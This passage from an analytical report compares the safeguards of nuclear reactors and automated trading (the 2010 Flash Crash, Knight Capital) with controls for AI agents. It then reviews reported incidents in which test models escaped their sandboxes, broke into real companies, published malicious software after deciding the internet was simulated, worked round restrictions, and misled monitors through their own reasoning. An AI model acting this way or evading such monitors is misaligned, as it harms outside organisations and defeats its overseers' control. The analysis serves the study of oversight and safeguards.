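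AI developers have nothing comparable. They can test a model for dangerous abilities, but they have no theory for predicting the score at which control would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even Fermi could have been unlucky. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the bomb was three times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

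Nobody understands financial markets as well as Fermi understood neutrons, so automated trading is a better guide to what people can do without that kind of knowledge. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell more than 5 per cent in five minutes and recovered nearly all of it a few minutes later. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a joint work with the SEC, sets out what happened:

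- **2.32 p.m.** An investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, for about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume and took no account of the price.
- **2.41 to 2.45 p.m.** High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought many of the contracts and began selling them. They passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.
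- **2.45 p.m. and 28 seconds.** The exchange's computers detected that the price was about to fall too far and stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
- **By about 3 p.m.** Most individual shares had recovered too, but the pause had not covered them, and some had traded for as little as a penny.

CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and that about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the SEC, told the Senate in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that the prices of 326 securities had fallen by more than 60 per cent and that the exchanges had cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

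The selling program sped up when it should have slowed down. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts. Some people think the regulators blamed the program too much. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London with misleading the market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, but people still dispute how much he contributed.

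The five-second pause is the most instructive part, because five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is crashing. The regulators did not publish their full explanation until 30 September. The pause worked because it gave buyers and their computers a chance to respond to the low price. It also did hardly any harm, so the exchange could use it without knowing what was wrong. This limits Yudkowsky and Soares's lesson, since the exchange only had to recognise that a price was falling too fast and know that it could stop safely.

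A five-second pause might not work so well every time. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee praised the pause but thought five seconds could be too short if important news was moving the market. The older market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger during the Flash Crash because they required a larger fall.

Schapiro listed the rules that followed within seven months. Exchanges began halting trade in a large company's shares if the price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. They also agreed in advance which trades they would cancel after a disruption, instead of choosing a cut-off afterwards. They stopped traders from posting offers too far from the market price to be serious, such as an offer to buy at a penny. A new market access rule required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange.

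Exchanges have since added more pauses. CME Group, whose pause ended the 2010 crash, stops trading for two minutes when S&P 500 futures move more than 3.5 per cent within an hour outside US trading hours, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A separate safeguard stops trading for a few seconds when prices move too fast. Interactive Brokers recorded several of these shorter stops on 9 April 2025, after an announcement about US tariffs.

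### Knight Capital

Despite the market access rule, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its limits were not connected to the machine they were supposed to control.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a small mistake by a technician, who missed one of eight servers when installing new software. That server still had a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting that should have turned on the new software turned on the old program there instead. The old program used to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and did not retest the program.

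In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9.30 a.m., Knight's system made 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, as it tried to fill 212 small orders. It built up roughly $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. The eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the system ran.

Knight failed the timing condition mainly because its staff did not stop the system soon enough after they noticed the problem. Senior staff saw a huge position building up as soon as trading began, but they spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began making the same mistake. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the old program between 8.01 a.m. and the market's opening, but nobody acted on them because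 Knight had not designed them as alerts.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were piling up. If the positions grew steadily, they passed the limit in about a second. But the limit could not block orders. Knight's main monitoring tool did not display it, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy, so somebody had to remember the limit, notice that the firm had passed it and decide to act.

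The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the failure, and that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight had a warning the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally using test data in live trading. It fixed that system without checking whether others could also send bad orders. Within a year of the larger loss, Knight had merged with another firm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to control AI because failure is bad for business, but Knight had the same incentive, as well as a legal duty, and still lacked adequate controls.

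### What the two have in common

Reactors and trading systems rely on four similar methods, some of which are also on Narayanan and Kapoor's list of controls for AI.

| Method | Nuclear reactor | Automated trading | Possible version for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Maximum power and speed of growth | Maximum order size and price change | Spending caps and restricted access |
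| Automatic safeguards as fast as the machine | Safety rods that enter when a reading is too high | Checks on every order before it leaves | Software that checks every action before it takes effect |
| Delay | Delayed neutrons | Pauses of seconds or minutes | A waiting period before irreversible actions |
| Self-limiting design | A reaction that weakens as it heats up | Programs that stop after a set loss | Permissions that expire unless a person renews them |

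The delay in the reactor occurs naturally, but exchanges had to add their own. AI developers mostly have to do the same, because an agent that works through software meets few physical delays. A firm can also remove a delay it added.

All four methods should work well on an agent that simply makes mistakes. A coding agent that misreads an instruction and starts deleting thousands of customer records is behaving much like Knight's old program, and an automatic cap on deletions would stop it.

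Even then, the safeguard needs a measurable sign of danger. Neutron intensity is a good one in a reactor, and price changes are a fairly good one in a market, but general office work has no equivalent. An email that confirms a meeting and one that gives away a trade secret may be the same length and go through the same program. Caps work well against harm that accumulates, such as thousands of deletions, but may miss a single harmful act.

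The safeguard also needs a safe state to put the machine in. Most agents can stop halfway through a task without hurting anyone, but an agent that managed a power grid or a hospital's drug supply could not. Something else would have to take over, just as the fuel at Fukushima still needed cooling after the reactors shut down.

### A hazard and an opponent

The methods are harder to make reliable if an agent works against them. A reactor's safety rod may jam or wear out, but the reactor has no model of its operators and does not look for ways around its limits.

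When engineers calculate how safe a machine is, they assume that emergencies arise by chance. If each of two safeguards fails once in every 1,000 emergencies, and the failures are independent, both will fail in about one emergency in a million. This reasoning breaks down against an opponent, because an opponent doesn't create situations at random. If both safeguards fail in some rare situation, a clever opponent will try to bring it about, and a fast one can do far more searching for it than the defenders did to rule it out.

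This matters even when an agent isn't hostile. The coding agent removed the online shop's fraud check only because the check slowed the page down.

Of the four methods, restricted access holds up best under this kind of pressure. An agent that never had the company's bank password cannot use it unless it gets the password elsewhere. A delay also holds up well if somebody else enforces it, as when a bank holds a large transfer overnight. A threshold is weaker, because an agent that can identify the threshold can plan to stay below it.

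Self-limiting design changes the most when applied to agents. A self-limiting reactor loses power as it heats up because of the physics of uranium and water, which no one can manipulate. An agent that has learned in training to hold back when it is unsure may be just as safe in practice, but only if the training worked, so relying on this safeguard means relying on the agent's alignment. Permissions that expire avoid this problem because software outside the agent enforces them.

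People who think AI is governable can answer that engineers have plenty of experience with opponents. Banks, email providers and armed forces have had to defend computers against people who study their defences and adapt. Security engineers plan for deliberate attacks, not just random failures. They follow a principle from the nineteenth century, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Market regulators face opponents too, and by the 2010 crash the SEC had a unit devoted to catching manipulators.

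Defenders also have advantages over an AI agent that they lack over a foreign hacker. They own the computers it runs on and can record everything it does. After an incident, they can put copies of it back in the same situation to see how the copies behave.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks safeguards work only on machines that cannot adapt. But computer security has a much worse record than nuclear engineering. Criminals regularly break into well-defended companies, and people live with this because most victims recover. Police can also arrest some attackers, who until recently worked mostly at human speed. Schapiro told the Senate that her investigators were struggling even with human manipulators who used fast computers. The investigators had to trace suspicious trades by hand through several layers of brokers, and she asked for tools that could keep up with traders who placed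 thousands of orders a second.

If AI agents fail mainly by accident, careful engineering could make serious failures very rare, as it has in most nuclear reactors. But if agents work against their safeguards, the security record gives people reason to expect that some will succeed, and they should plan to survive it. Such planning may be enough when the worst outcome is a stolen database, but not when it is irreversible harm to a whole country.

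### Machines that oversee machines

Schapiro's request for faster tools points to the usual way to handle speed, which is to have machines monitor for danger. The safety device at Chicago and the exchange's five-second pause were both simple versions of this. For AI agents, a developer can have a second AI model read each proposed action and block any that look harmful.

Such a monitor can keep up because a language model can take in a long text largely in parallel, so it reads much faster than it writes. A monitor might need only a second or two to read what an agent spent a minute writing. The slow executive in Aguirre's analogy could read less than 1 per cent of her staff's notes, but a monitor could read them all and flag the worrying ones for her.

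This reduces the human time that control requires, though not to zero. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take a person more than eight hours. An agent working ten times as fast would need ten people to check its alarms.

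The alternative is to let the monitor stop the agent by itself. This works in trading because each pause lasts only a few seconds, so an exchange can accept many unnecessary ones. After the 2010 crash, Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, called for more such "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. Similarly, if an AI monitor only makes an agent wait for a second check, a false alarm does little harm. If a false alarm cancels a week's work, the owner will probably make the monitor less sensitive.

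The main objection is that people have to be able to trust the monitor. The safety device at Chicago consisted of detectors, an amplifier, magnets, catches and weights, and the physicists could test every part. To decide whether a long program hides something harmful, a monitor needs to understand the program almost as well as the agent that wrote it. But if the monitor is that capable, people have nearly as much reason to question its alignment as the agent's.

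A second monitor helps only if it catches harmful actions that the first one misses. If two monitors each miss one harmful action in ten, together they miss one in a hundred when their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten when they miss the same actions. The true miss rate could be higher than any test suggests if the agent is trying to deceive the monitors, because it writes much of what they read.

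Developers could instead use an older, weaker model as the monitor, because it is probably not capable enough to plot against them. It would be easier to trust but would understand less of what it read. This trade-off gets worse as the gap in capability between the monitor and the agent grows. A weak monitor may still answer simple questions well, such as whether an agent has touched files unrelated to its task.

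People can also test a monitor without understanding how it works. Airports test their security staff by sending fake weapons through the scanners and counting how many get through. A developer could similarly slip harmful actions into an agent's work and measure how many the monitor catches. But the test would cover only the kinds of harm that somebody had thought to include, and a misaligned monitor might recognise it as a test.

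A sensible arrangement would therefore use an AI monitor to look for harm that no fixed rule would catch, alongside spending caps, restricted access and waiting periods that apply whether or not the monitor notices anything. Knight had people watching and a nominal limit, but it needed a limit that could stop orders without human intervention. If an AI monitor fails, such limits cap the damage at whatever the agent's permissions allow, so they offer little protection to a company that gives its agent access to everything.

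## What recent incidents show about noticing and stopping agents in time

Knight Capital's staff saw almost immediately that something was wrong, but took 45 minutes to stop their trading system. In most of the AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026, nobody noticed a problem until the agent had finished. Some disclosures are detailed enough to check against the timing condition, under which people can prevent a harm only if they notice, decide and act before it becomes irreversible.

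### Break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The news led Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

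In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises where a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret that testers have hidden there. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the practice computers were connected because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had misunderstood each other. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard when testers want to measure everything a model can do. One incident consisted of four runs against the same company, so there were seven runs in total. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours each, but Anthropic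 has not published their individual lengths.

| Model | When people found the incident | What ended the run | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2026, about seven months later | The model used up its allowance of tokens | It took over an outside machine and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | 24 July 2026 | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding | It copied a real company's user data and deleted an account |
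| Claude Mythos 5 | 24 July 2026 | The session timed out | Its malicious software ran on 15 outside systems, and it entered a security firm's database |
| Unreleased research model | 24 July 2026 | The model recognised a real company and stopped | It broke into one company's systems |

Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave it internet access.

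### How much time people had

The Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions over 10 to 34 hours, an average of one every 19 to 65 seconds. A person can type commands about as quickly, though one of the model's commands might run a whole program.

At about the 67th action, the model decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public website from which programmers install software. It published the package at about the 1,400th action. If the actions were evenly spaced, a supervisor had between 7 and 24 hours to step in, so the 3.5-hour response in the earlier example would have been fast enough. The model's reasoning also contained a clear warning. Soon after choosing the plan, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it had reached was probably simulated, and carried on.

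There was much less time to stop the package once it was public. PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. If so, it was luck that no ordinary programmers ran it.

The closely studied Opus 4.7 run would have been far harder to interrupt. The model spent about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions attacking the practice target, as instructed, and only then found a real company with almost the same name. It was downloading the email addresses of the company's users about 25 actions after finding the company, and it deleted an account after about 95. Again assuming that the actions were evenly spaced, that left 7 to 25 minutes to prevent the download and roughly 30 to 90 minutes to prevent the deletion. A 3.5-hour response would have been too slow to prevent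 either. Stopping the run in time would have required someone watching it live or an automatic safeguard that could act without human intervention.

Nobody was watching either run. The earliest of the three incidents found in July dated from April. It took weeks or months to notice the incidents, but Anthropic then decided what to do and acted in less than a day. The agents' speed hardly mattered, since a person doing the same work by hand would also have finished long before anyone looked.

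Understanding what had happened took even longer. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. By September it thought instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation, the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

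Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what the models had written. Wiener warned in 1960 that people might not understand a machine's work until it was too late for criticism to be useful. In this case, the researchers had a complete record of the work and still needed about six weeks to correct their first explanation.

### Why the agents stopped

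No supervisor helped end any of the incidents in the table. In the January incident, the model accidentally made its practice target unreachable, identified the task as impossible and used a command that should have ended the run. The command failed because Anthropic had set up the testing software incorrectly. The model tried to stop seven more times, but between attempts it kept looking for a way to finish the task and got into somebody else's machine as a result.

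A working way to end the task might have prevented that. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run from the point where its own target had disappeared, this time telling it that it could end an impossible task without penalty. The model ended the task within four turns in every replay.

The research model's decision to stop was less dependable than it appears in the table. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within the next ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It might still have stopped later, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was.

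Written instructions to stop may also lose their effect within a few turns. The researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added message telling the model to leave alone any system that its task did not name. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when the message came three turns earlier. A supervisor who types an instruction therefore has much weaker control than one who can shut down the program that carries out the model's requests.

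In these four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, evade oversight, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the assigned task. The agents do not fit Aguirre's picture of an agent that fights for control, since none of them resisted being stopped. But nobody tried to stop them while they were running, so the incidents are poor evidence of what would have happened if somebody had. When an automatic monitor blocked Mythos 5's actions in replays, the model often tried something similar but did not mount a sophisticated attack on the monitor. OpenAI's models went further and broke through the barrier around their test environment.

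### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had given it the job of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found out when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable. It is unclear how much of that time Anthropic spent finding the tip and how much it spent deciding to report it.

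The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. Marking it as spam did not require knowing that the sender was an AI. If the tip had reached the police, detectives could have spent nearly twelve weeks on a false lead before anyone corrected it.

Speed poses a different problem here than in the security tests. An agent can submit a form in a moment, and the submission usually cannot be withdrawn, so even an attentive supervisor will notice a mistake too late. The useful safeguards are requiring a person to approve such forms before the agent submits them and filtering submissions at the receiving end.

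The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude got round restrictions to reach data or used a flaw in a website's software. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins. It called most of them "persistence", which it defined, as quoted in Fortune, as working round a restriction instead of stopping when a task cannot be completed as given.

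These cases came to light during a review that had begun in July. In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident that it could monitor its agents. It could have restricted access earlier, but doing so makes some tests less realistic, which helps explain why a developer might put it off.

### An espionage campaign

In the incidents so far, the agents' own developer had failed to keep track of them. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic found in September 2025, the people directing the agents did not want to stop them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, which used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made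 perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second, which was too fast for a person to review each one as it came in. That is dozens of times the average pace of the Mythos 5 run, though several copies of Claude were working at once, and a request may involve less work than an action in a test.

The operators had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing their clients' defences. This kept the campaign going for a while, but its sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Working fast therefore made the attackers easier to notice. An agent avoiding detection might have to work more slowly, which would give people more time to stop it.

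Anthropic then spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it identified them and warning the targets. It has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it took to notice the attack. Ten days is quick for such an investigation, but even at one request per second, an account that stayed open throughout could have made 864,000 requests.

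Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or invented login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. Better models will probably make fewer things up, and attackers will then have less reason to stop and check. Anthropic (2026) described further cases of misuse, from December 2025 to August 2026, and warned that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

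### What a monitor would have caught

After the break-ins, Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on the records of the three incidents it had found in July. One was the monitor that customers can use with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to check actions before they take effect. Anthropic found that this monitor would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, probably enough to prevent most of the harm. But it would have blocked only 7 per cent of the research model's actions, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary security exercise, and the monitor had instructions to allow such exercises.

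Another monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's repeated statements in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. An agent can therefore mislead its monitor without trying to. Removing the reasoning helped in this case, but the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written that it was causing harm.

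Anthropic has since built monitors that halt a run when a model tests the limits of its environment or reaches the internet unexpectedly, and these reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Detection was easier because the signal is clear (a computer either has an internet connection or does not) and because Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong when it built the monitors.

Monitors that depend on a model's written reasoning may become less effective. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

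### Whether the delays can be mended

People who think AI is governable can blame most of these delays on bad configuration and weak monitoring, both of which companies know how to improve. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the Hugging Face break-in mainly a failure of containment. He thought that both it and Anthropic's cases showed that security practices three decades old still decide the outcome. Much of the evidence supports him. An open connection, a broken exit command and unread records all have familiar remedies, and once Anthropic looked for incidents, it found three in a day, with AI doing much of the searching.

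People who expect control to fail can reply that these were easy cases. The agents worked at roughly human pace and hid nothing. They left a full record of their actions, often with an explanation, and their supervisors knew as much about AI as anyone. If supervisors noticed problems so late even here, they would presumably do worse against an agent that was faster or tried to avoid attention.

The length of the delays fits the first explanation better. Months passed because nobody was looking, which a company can decide to change. Live monitoring might have cut the time to notice from months to seconds. No plausible increase in the agents' speed would cancel out that gain, at least for agents that are not hiding.

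It is less clear that companies will stop making mistakes of this kind. Anthropic's tests had an internet connection that nobody knew about, and its testing software had an exit command that did not work. Both mistakes were simple, like the Knight Capital technician's failure to notice a server, and people whose job is testing AI did not catch them. Better procedures would make such errors rarer, but a sensible plan for controlling agents has to assume that some will happen. OpenAI's case is harder to blame on configuration, since its models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

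Commercial pressure also played a part, though in a milder form than Aguirre describes. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training intended to teach the model to respect boundaries and accept failure when a task was impossible. The company chose the version without it because staff found that version much more usable and tests at the time showed only a slight difference in alignment. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

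Training has improved since then. In simulated exercises modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only when they had correctly described their surroundings as simulated. This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as simulated.

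Nearly all of these improvements came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted the break-ins, and the company began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in of its own. Learning from failures works when the damage is a stolen database or a false tip, and it is how exchanges improved their safeguards after 2010. It would not work for the kind of failure Yudkowsky has in mind, which would leave nobody able to correct it.

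The public record also contains only the incidents that somebody found. Anthropic was able to find a break-in from January because it had kept the transcript and could search hundreds of millions of others. An ordinary business that lets an agent use the internet may keep no such records, and if its agent broke into another company's systems, perhaps neither company would ever know.
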